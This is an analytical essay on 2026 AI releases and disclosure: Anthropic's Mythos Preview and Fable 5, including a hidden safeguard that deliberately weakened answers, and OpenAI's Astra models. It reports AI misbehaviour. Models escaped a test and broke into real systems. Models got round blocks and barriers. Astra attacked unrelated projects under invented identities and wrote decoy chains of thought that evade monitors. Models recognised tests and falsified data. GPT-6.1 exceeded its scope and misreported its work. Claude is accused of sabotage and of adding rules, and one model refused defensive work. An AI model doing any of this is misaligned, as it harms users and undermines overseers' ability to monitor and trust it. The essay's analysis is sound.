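The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports tests of complete attacks. In a simulated company network, the model had to complete 32 steps, from scouting to full control, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

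The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. These findings support a serious warning, since many real networks are weakly defended, but they do not show that the model could break into anything.

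Anthropic also made some of its evidence sound stronger than it was. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had developed working Firefox exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out the sandbox, one of the browser's main defenses. According to the system card, almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, so the 181 successes were not 181 different ways into Firefox. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models.

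Similarly, the Glasswing announcement cites a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, as one of its three main examples. In the technical post, Carlini and colleagues say the flaw wasn't critical and would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Anthropic disclosed all these limits, but only in documents that few readers of the announcement would open.

### The two versions of Mythos Preview

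Some observers argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released without any cyber catastrophe. Epoch AI traced much of the disagreement to a mix-up over checkpoints. Anthropic had given outside testers an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, whose benchmark results were very close to GPT-5.5's. The version the Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger.

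In the AI Security Institute's first report, Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The institute later found that the April version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute didn't identify which checkpoint it tested for the first report, but the results match those that Anthropic's system card attributes to an "early snapshot".

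The choice of benchmarks added to the confusion. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on many of the tests that people first used to compare them, so even a large difference in ability would hardly have shown. Researchers later published harder tests, such as ExploitBench, on which the April version of Mythos Preview scored 69% and GPT-5.5 scored 34%.

The skeptics correctly described the results they had, but they were wrong about the model Anthropic had restricted. Anthropic could have prevented some of the confusion by giving the two versions different names.

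### Contradiction or changed conditions?

A critic who thinks Anthropic contradicted itself can point to the timing. In April, the company wrote that defending the world's software "might take years", and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Nine weeks later, it released a stronger model to the public. In its launch post, Anthropic justified the release almost entirely by pointing to the new safeguards. It did not claim that defenders had finished their work or say how much they had done.

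Anthropic also had a clear commercial motive. Nolan pointed out that it launched Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. The model cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic said it wanted to release it "both safely and quickly". In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by transferring staff. It could have done this because it was in a hurry to sell the model or because it believed the safeguards were essential. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan that the company released the model when it did because it had become more confident in the guardrails.

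The critic's best argument is that outsiders could not check the evidence. Because few of the vulnerabilities had been repaired, Anthropic kept almost all of them secret, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". To partly address this, they published hashes of some of their files. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same code. Once Anthropic publishes a file, anyone can use its hash to confirm that it existed in April, but until then, as Carlini and colleagues admit, the file could be empty.

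They promised to publish each one within 135 days of reporting the vulnerability. The deadline for one reported on the day of the announcement was August 20, ten weeks after Fable 5 went on sale. The public therefore had to take much of the April warning and most of the June reassurance on trust.

However, keeping unfixed flaws secret is normal in computer security, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Outsiders had also checked some of the claims by June. The AI Security Institute had tested the model's attacks, and the developers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had fixed the flaws in Anthropic's main examples.

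The argument that Anthropic was consistent starts with its published statement in April that it would need safeguards before offering such models widely. It added safeguards before releasing Fable 5. It also maintained its warning, writing in the June launch post that Fable 5 could cause "serious damage" without safeguards, and it continued to restrict the version with fewer of them. In October 2026, security teams still had to apply for its advanced cyber abilities. Anthropic would have had little reason to keep restricting access if it didn't believe its warning.

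The safeguards annoyed customers by blocking harmless work. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, which it said "carries real costs". These are only moderately costly signals, because a company selling a powerful hacking model without safeguards would have faced lawsuits and regulators.

The argument that Anthropic gave defenders a head start is only partly convincing. The rise in published vulnerabilities suggests that software makers used the nine weeks, and after June they still had a head start over attackers who can't get past Fable 5's safeguards. But if someone finds a universal jailbreak, attackers will have the model's full abilities while many of the flaws may still be unfixed.

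On balance, Anthropic did not contradict what it wrote in April. The press summary, "too dangerous to release", suggests otherwise because it leaves out Anthropic's condition. The danger was real for exploits, less clearly new for finding vulnerabilities, and unproven against well-defended networks. Commercial pressure may well have influenced the release date, but the evidence doesn't show that Anthropic lowered its standard to meet that date.

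Nobody can rule that out either, because Anthropic never said in April how good the safeguards would have to be. It could have named a test then, such as independent attackers spending a set number of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Outsiders could then have compared the June results with the April standard without seeing any unpatched vulnerabilities.

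## What do unannounced changes to a model do to developers' trust?

At launch, Anthropic did not tell users when one of Fable 5's safeguards was affecting their answers. If someone asked for help building advanced AI, such as designing chips or the software for training a large model, Fable 5 might give a deliberately weakened answer that looked like any other. Anthropic weakened these answers by altering the request or adjusting the model as it ran. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

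Developers began protesting within hours of the launch on June 9, 2026. Anthropic kept the limit, but by June 11 it had apologized and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, as requests about hacking already did.

### Was the limit a secret?

Anthropic disclosed the restriction on Fable 5 in the model's original system card. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, quoted the card on June 10 as saying that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". A reader had quoted the same paragraph on Hacker News on launch day, less than an hour after someone posted a link to the card. In the change log of the revised card, Anthropic confirms that an earlier version described the safeguard. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported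 that the documentation did not disclose the restriction and that researchers had found Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. The critics seem to have learned about the limit from the card, since none of the published complaints from June includes an answer that someone had shown to be weakened.

Engadget's mistake is understandable. The card ran to 319 pages, and most customers would have read the launch post instead. The section on new safeguards in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). It says that "users will be informed whenever this occurs" and doesn't mention AI development. A careful reader of that section would have had good reason to believe Fable 5 had no silent limits.

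Anthropic published the policy but did not notify the people it affected. Critics could object because the policy was public, and they quickly did. But even a developer who had memorized the card couldn't tell whether a particular bad answer came from the safeguard or from an ordinary mistake. Putting the policy in the first paragraph of the launch post would not have solved this, because a developer would know to try another model only if a notice came with the answer.

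### Why developers objected

Developers paid $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens to use Fable 5, so a long job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens cost $20. Anthropic would presumably have charged the same for a weakened answer, since a discount would have revealed the limit. The time a programmer spends looking for a fault in the wrong place is likely to be a bigger loss than the money.

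Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% is an average over all customers, so the limit could affect a few of them far more often. Suppose all the weakened answers went to 0.1% of organizations. If these sent an average amount of traffic, they would account for 0.1% of requests, and the limit would affect about 30% of those. If they sent ten times the average, it would still affect 3% of theirs. Anyone outside this group would probably never encounter the limit.

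A hidden change can also ruin an evaluation. Anthropic's card includes an example of a visible change that avoided this problem. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 triggered a safeguard in 20.9% of its trials, and Opus 4.8 completed those trials. The testers could explain the gap because they could count these trials. If Fable 5 had simply given worse answers, an outside tester would have concluded that it was weaker at coding. Similarly, a researcher who uses a model to try out training methods might abandon a good idea because the model deliberately carried it out badly.

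Goldman (2026) collected some of the reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Goldman noted that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The critics' posts don't show how many developers changed their opinion of the company or stopped using Claude.

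Others objected to the limit whether or not it was visible, so Anthropic's reversal did not address their complaints. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. *The Batch*, a newsletter for AI developers, made a similar complaint in *Behold Mythos!*, comparing the policy to Microsoft forbidding people to write competing programs on Windows.

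Anthropic says it worries that Claude could speed up other developers who lack comparable safeguards, though it admits in the card that it is unsure how severe this risk is. The limit also protects Anthropic's business. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered either motive a legitimate reason not to help competitors build frontier models, but called the secrecy a serious mistake.

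### The case for hiding it

Anthropic explained its choice in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Users who can see a safeguard working can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so a visible safeguard has to catch many variations and takes time to build. A hidden safeguard gives users no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it at a narrower set of requests, with "very few false positives", and launch sooner. Anthropic now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should be able to see what safeguards there are and why.

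The argument about probing is sound, and the switch did have a drawback. Anthropic's spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the new classifiers. But a false positive does much more damage when nobody knows about it. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens ten answers, and each wastes eight hours of a programmer's time, while a visible one wrongly blocks a thousand requests, and each wastes a minute. The hidden safeguard wastes 80 hours and the visible one about 17, even though the visible one makes a hundred times as many mistakes.

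Secrecy would also have been less useful against the people Anthropic was most worried about. A company that can build a frontier model can read a system card, and it can afford to test Fable 5 and a rival model on the same problems to see where Fable 5 does unusually badly. A small research team would find such testing much harder.

Between June 9 and June 11, Anthropic learned how strongly its customers objected to the safeguard, and it changed its mind without citing any new evidence about the safeguard itself. It had known before the launch that the limit was invisible, and had found in testing that some prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. Customers' objections are a good reason to change a policy, but the reversal suggests that Anthropic had either not asked many outside developers beforehand or not taken their likely reaction seriously.

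### Losing GPT-4o overnight

Unlike a hidden change, OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 was visible to everyone, but nobody had time to prepare. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) cites release notes from August 7, which stated that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o and several other models when GPT-5 launched. GPT-5 launched the same day. When people reopened an old conversation, ChatGPT switched it to the nearest GPT-5 model.

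OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o to spare users from choosing between confusingly named models. Many people preferred GPT-4o for creative work or liked its manner, and they complained loudly enough that Sam Altman announced its return for paying customers the next day. On August 12, he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman called it "a mistake" to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on in their work.

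Developers who used GPT-4o through the API kept their access when OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* that OpenAI already warned its enterprise customers before such changes. OpenAI had therefore recognized that businesses need time to adapt, but had not expected ordinary users to need it too.

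There was also a case for retiring the model. A week earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, pointed out that people who relied on the model for advice could also be hurt by losing it without warning. A few weeks' notice would have helped them without keeping the model in use indefinitely.

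OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on January 29, 2026, and carried it out on February 13. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had made newer models warmer and easier to customize, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It's unclear whether that is a share of all users or only of the paying customers to whom OpenAI had restored the model. If it is a share of all users, GPT-4o may have been much more popular among those paying customers. Fifteen days' notice is better than none, but hardly "plenty". By May, OpenAI was giving more notice, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

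### When the company doesn't know either

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude had become worse, and many suspected Anthropic of lowering its quality to save money. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on September 17, Anthropic confirmed that the answers had got worse but blamed three bugs. It said it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load".

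The first bug appeared on August 5 and initially sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations. On August 29, Anthropic changed how it distributed work among its servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had one bad session after another while others noticed nothing. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, a fault in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, could make Claude discard the most likely next word.

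Anthropic's explanation is convincing because it gives dates, specific symptoms and technical causes for the bugs, and putting random Thai characters in responses would not have saved the company money. It is also unflattering. Users noticed the problem in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Willison (2025) was glad to see so much detail, but thought the episode had damaged Anthropic's reputation for reliability.

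A company can't notify users of a fault it hasn't found, but it can tell them that it is looking. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), has dated updates from before the full report. These updates came too late to save developers whose products had problems in August from checking their own code.

### The accusation that Opus 4.6 had been weakened

In April 2026 BridgeMind, which runs the BridgeBench benchmark, said that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed" (secretly weakened) after its accuracy on a hallucination test fell from 83.3% the week before to 68.3%. The post spread widely, but Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, reported that the first test had six tasks and the second had 30.

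The computer scientist Paul Calcraft compared only the six tasks that both tests included. Opus 4.6 had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single fabricated answer, and BridgeMind had not repeated either run. (Okoth doesn't explain why the earlier score is 87.6% here and 83.3% in the post.) Even if all 30 tasks had been equally hard, the original comparison would have been very weak. Treating each task as right or wrong, the standard error of the difference is

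√(0.833 × 0.167/6 + 0.683 × 0.317/30) ≈ 0.17

or 17 percentage points, which is more than the 15-point drop.

BridgeMind had no good evidence, but some users were right to think that Claude Code had become worse that spring. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three causes:

| Change to Claude Code | Introduced | Undone |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to shorten waits | March 4 | April 7 |
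| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle | March 26 | April 10 |
| Instruction to keep answers short, which hurt coding | April 16 | April 20 |

None of the three changes was active on April 13, when Okoth reported the accusation, and Anthropic says none affected the API, so they don't support BridgeMind's comparison. They also don't explain everything in Okoth's article, which mentions an analysis of more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions that found reasoning depth had fallen 67% by late February, before the first change. Okoth suggests that a new feature that let the model decide how much to reason partly explains the fall.

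Anthropic had told users about the lower default in a message inside the product, though most people left the setting alone. The instruction to be brief is more worrying for developers, because Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a problem. It found a 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of tests during the investigation.

In the same post, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Less than seven weeks later, it released Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to make some answers worse. Anthropic probably meant the general quality of its service, not safeguards against particular uses, but the sentence makes no such exception. A developer who remembers it has a reason to read the company's next denial more carefully.

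### Telling a real change from noise

The best evidence of a switch between models is a record of which model answered. In February 2026, OpenAI began sending some requests for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2 when automatic monitors suspected hacking. OpenAI disclosed the practice in *Cyber Safety* but was still adding notices to its tools. One developer found the switch anyway, and the log in the Hacker News thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* has "gpt-5.2" in the field for the model's name. The log identifies the model for that request without any need for statistics. A similar log would not have revealed Fable 5's hidden limit, because Fable 5 was still giving the answers.

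Without such a record, a developer can keep a fixed set of tasks and run it regularly with the same settings. The set has to be large. If a model normally gets a share *p* of the tasks right, and the developer wants a drop of size *d* to equal two standard errors, each run needs about

*n* = 8*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

tasks. For a model that scores 80%, a 15-point drop takes 57 tasks and a 3-point drop takes about 1,400. Even then, luck would hide a real drop of that size about half the time. Comparing results task by task, and running each task several times, reduces the number needed. Few developers will do all this for every model they use, so most complaints will rest on impressions. Those impressions were correct in August 2025, when Anthropic's own tests found nothing.

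A general test would also miss a limit on one narrow topic. If a safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, a developer who runs 10,000 typical requests will encounter it about three times. To find it, the developer would need many tasks on the suspected topic, a similar set on another topic, and a second model for comparison. If Fable 5 did worse than its predecessor only on AI development, that would be reason to suspect a hidden limit, though Anthropic might instead have trained it badly for that work.

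Many people ask the model itself what it did. In November 2026, several users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed TechCrunch's account of the dispute. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, said Claude tried to undermine AI research at every stage and would admit a mistake when challenged. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, said Claude had quietly added rules to ignore users' stated preferences about skin color. Drew Breunig, another founder, pointed out that such confessions prove nothing, because a model will nearly always apologize when a frustrated user accuses it. Breunig also thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people doing advanced AI research.

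Kozloski also published logs of the work, which are better evidence than an apology. They may show that Claude interfered with the task, but they can't show that Anthropic trained it to. Anthropic denied doing so. According to Levytam (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, the company said it had removed Fable 5's undisclosed safeguards in June and blamed some of the new reports on excessive caution. Edwin Arbus of its communications team said some critics were relying on outdated system cards.

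Anthropic had disclosed that it limited Fable 5.2's progress in some of the research skills that would most directly speed up AI development, which complicated the denial. Arbus said this made the model less capable at those tasks but did not make it sabotage them. The distinction matters because a developer can measure a constant weakness and plan around it, but can't do that with a safeguard that switches on unannounced. However, nobody could tell the two apart from a single disappointing answer.

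Arbus added that models without this change to their training also stuck too rigidly to rules they had made up during long tasks. Developers can check that claim by giving one of those models the same job several times. If it interferes as often as Fable 5.2 does, the limit on AI research is unlikely to be the cause.

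## Why did OpenAI delay, release and then withhold Astra models?

In a little over three months of 2026, OpenAI slowed its work on a model called Astra, released it as GPT-6 Astra, canceled the next version, and released the one after that. Most of these decisions are compatible with each other, although the headlines alone made the company seem to change its mind every few weeks. Outsiders could check only some of the evidence behind the decisions.

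| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Said Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and paused some internal work with it |
| August 18 | Announced a further pause in some model work |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run |
| September 1 | Confirmed the Critical rating and announced limits on access to Astra's hacking abilities |
| September 3 | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra in phases |
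| September 28 | Canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October |
| November 17 | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

### Why Astra was late

In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some model training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved its security.

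On August 7, the company gave a second reason for going slowly. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, based on tests from the previous few days. Its safety framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, so it paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing progress on one of its own models over hacking concerns. (Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview in April was about releasing the model, not developing it.)

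OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). It used the same definition of Critical as on August 7, so the threshold had not changed between the warning and the release, although OpenAI had said in the meantime that it was rewriting the framework.

The August 18 announcement raised a different concern. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He also told a newsletter that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Axios took the post as a sign that Astra itself was misaligned, though neither quotation mentions Astra.

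OpenAI's statements make it hard to tell how much work it stopped. On September 1, a spokesperson told reporters that "everything was paused after Hugging Face", but OpenAI's post that day described a narrower pause. It said the company had paused "certain frontier training" for two weeks while continuing smaller-scale work, and had held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had better security. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28.

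The length of the delay is also unclear. The spokesperson said Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks", but OpenAI had not published a release date to measure this against. The delay probably cost the company some revenue, so it was more than talk, but outsiders can't tell how much revenue it lost.

### How a Critical model can go on sale

OpenAI's framework allows the company to release a Critical model, but only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The Critical rating depends on what the model could do without its full safeguards. OpenAI could therefore call Astra Critical and release it two days later without contradicting itself, though it has a lot of discretion in deciding what counts as sufficient.

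A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

To test this, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual defenses. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

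Astra's system card also includes results from Irregular, an outside security lab. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical rating therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own experts and two products, which the company left unnamed to protect their users. Two products are not "many" systems, so OpenAI may have been cautious in calling Astra Critical.

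The rating required OpenAI to do extra work, but it was also good advertising. Forlini reported that OpenAI wants to sell its models to companies that defend against hackers and considers these sales a critical source of revenue.

### The safeguards and who approved them

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%. This comparison may overstate Astra's advantage because, according to the system card, OpenAI generated the prompts to defeat earlier models and so expected those models to do badly. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes the result more convincing.

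Other AI systems watch for dangerous answers from Astra and can stop them partway through. OpenAI also added monitors that read Astra's reasoning and look for actions the user did not authorize, such as deleting files or copying private data. These monitors can pause a task, but they run alongside it, so Astra may do some damage before they react. Some developers' requests reach OpenAI in a form that lets it send an alert but not pause the work.

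The access limits probably do the most to keep Astra's hacking abilities from the public. OpenAI first gave the advanced abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure. It planned to extend them to approved defenders through its Daybreak Blue program. When testers asked for an exploit to demonstrate a flaw, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of the requests, and the version with Daybreak Blue access completed 92%. The hacking scores OpenAI published on September 1 came from the Daybreak Blue version, so they overstate what most customers could get.

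OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive work. This can be a serious problem in an emergency. Forlini reported that Hugging Face tried Anthropic's models while fighting off the July attack, but the models refused to help, so the company turned to an open-source Chinese model.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised on whether the safeguards were good enough, and the company's leaders decided that they were. Both relied on an internal report, which OpenAI published only in summary because the details might help attackers. Four private firms had looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it added protections against them. The outside testers could influence the decision but not block it. Critics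 of GPT-2's release had already complained in 2019 that OpenAI was judging its own work.

### Who could use Astra in September?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3, called Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that only a limited set of organizations had access that day, and that subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans would follow "within days". Subscribers who had read that OpenAI was "releasing" Astra that day had reason to be confused.

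OpenAI placed two separate restrictions on Astra. For the first few days, it limited who could use the model at all, and for longer, it limited who could use it for advanced hacking. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) treated these as one restriction, reporting that OpenAI would at first limit Astra to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities, and comparing this to Anthropic's restriction of Mythos. The comparison fits Astra's hacking abilities but not the model as a whole, which OpenAI intended to sell to ordinary subscribers almost immediately. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* was more accurate, explaining that Astra would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code but would not create exploits for the public.

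OpenAI could have avoided much of this with a small table in its launch post listing each group of customers, the date they would get Astra, and what Astra would refuse to do for them.

### "Our most aligned model to date"

OpenAI also called Astra "our most aligned model to date" on September 1, and two days later, on its launch page, called it the most aligned in the world. The alignment tests in the system card compare Astra only with OpenAI's own earlier models, so they can support the first claim but not the second.

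Astra did much better than Sol on most of these tests. When an automatic reviewer blocked an action, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did. When Sol met other barriers, such as a message denying it access, it looked for a way past them in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. In simulated office work, with the instructions customers get by default, 8.0% of Sol's runs and 3.0% of Astra's had a harmful side effect, such as an unauthorized payment.

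OpenAI also had both models repeat 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. If the flags are independent, the standard error of the difference is about

√(73 + 34) ≈ 10

The gap of 39 flags is nearly four standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

But OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Models such as Astra write out a chain of thought before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought than Sol and left out more of the evidence a monitor needs. It was also better at controlling what it wrote there. Among chains of thought of about a thousand tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In one test, OpenAI asked a history question and told Astra to think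 about something else. Astra wrote a chain of thought about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

A model can behave better than its predecessor and still be harder to monitor, which weakens the evidence that it behaves better. OpenAI identified misbehavior in the coding tasks by having a monitor judge the chain of thought, so it may have missed more of Astra's misbehavior than of Sol's.

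Worse monitoring probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. If Astra had misbehaved as often as Sol, the monitor would have had to catch less than half as large a share of Astra's cases as of Sol's (34/73 is about 47%). OpenAI's monitors can usually see a model's actions as well as its reasoning, and Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's. In the tests with barriers, OpenAI could also observe whether the model tried to get past them.

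Astra may also behave well because it picks up on signs that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside lab that studies deception in AI, had three days to test a nearly final version. At the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 50.6% of samples. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of 10,000 runs, compared with 36% of 100 runs for Sol. Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model so often recognized the test and the testing period was so short.

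OpenAI published all of this on launch day. It also wrote that it would not accept worse monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It didn't say what the limit was, so outsiders won't know if a future model crosses it.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a weakness that OpenAI's tests had missed. It tested whether Astra would stay within very difficult hacking exercises or attack outsiders to get the answers. In the exercises, earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra encountered, so it could not harm anyone.

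In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra targeted software projects unrelated to the exercise, sometimes inventing identities to win their maintainers' trust. This fell to 2 of 500 runs when AISI made it clearer that the internet was off limits. The practical lesson for customers is to tell Astra explicitly what it may not touch, though a well-aligned model should not need to be told to leave unrelated projects alone.

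OpenAI had run a similar test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that let models cheat on a very hard exercise by breaking into nearby systems. Sol did so about 55% of the time and Astra never did. Astra did not repeat this perfect result in AISI's version, which suggests that it had learned to avoid cheating in only some situations.

OpenAI included AISI's numbers for Astra in the system card. AISI published the comparison with earlier models on September 28, saying that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations "more frequently than previous OpenAI models". So the most aligned model OpenAI had released did worse on this test than the models it replaced. This may be partly because Astra is more capable and can keep up an attack that a weaker model would abandon.

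Astra often wondered in its reasoning whether the situation was real, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. The result would be less worrying if Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real. AISI was still investigating this possibility in September, but had good reason not to assume it. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar case, in which agents in one of its routine tests took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute later identified Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the model behind an attack of this type.

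### Why OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI called off GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*). People had expected a big improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without supervision, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, explained that GPT-6.1 had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorized and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

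These two faults are especially bad in combination. Someone who leaves a model to work alone for hours relies on its final report to find out what happened. The user can often repair the damage if the model honestly reports that it exceeded its authority, but may not know that anything needs repairing if the model hides what it did. GPT-6.1's main selling point was how much work it could do unsupervised, which made users more dependent on its reports and its faults more dangerous.

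Headlines about a model that "lied" and "cheated" give little idea of how often it did either. In tests of coding tasks at the highest effort, Sol, which OpenAI had already sold to the public, had misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 could therefore have been less honest than GPT-6 Astra but more honest than Sol, in which case OpenAI had raised its standards since Sol. If GPT-6.1 was less honest than Sol too, OpenAI could have withheld it without raising its standards. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited a New York Times report that the model had missed OpenAI's safety standards, which fits either possibility.

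### Was the cancellation a costly signal?

OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1, its best model, while it was preparing to go public, and it openly admitted that the model had behaved dishonestly. The cancellation is better evidence of good intentions than any statement about safety, because a company that cared only about revenue would have been tempted to release the model and fix it later.

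But a costly signal has to be too expensive for a company that doesn't mean it, and a purely commercial company might also have canceled GPT-6.1. Businesses do not want to pay for an assistant that misreports its work, and another incident like the one at Hugging Face would have been very expensive. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that OpenAI puts safety first and that it puts revenue first. Suppose also that a safety-first company would cancel such a model 90% of the time. If a revenue-first company would do so only 10% of the time, the cancellation should raise the probability that OpenAI puts safety first to

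0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

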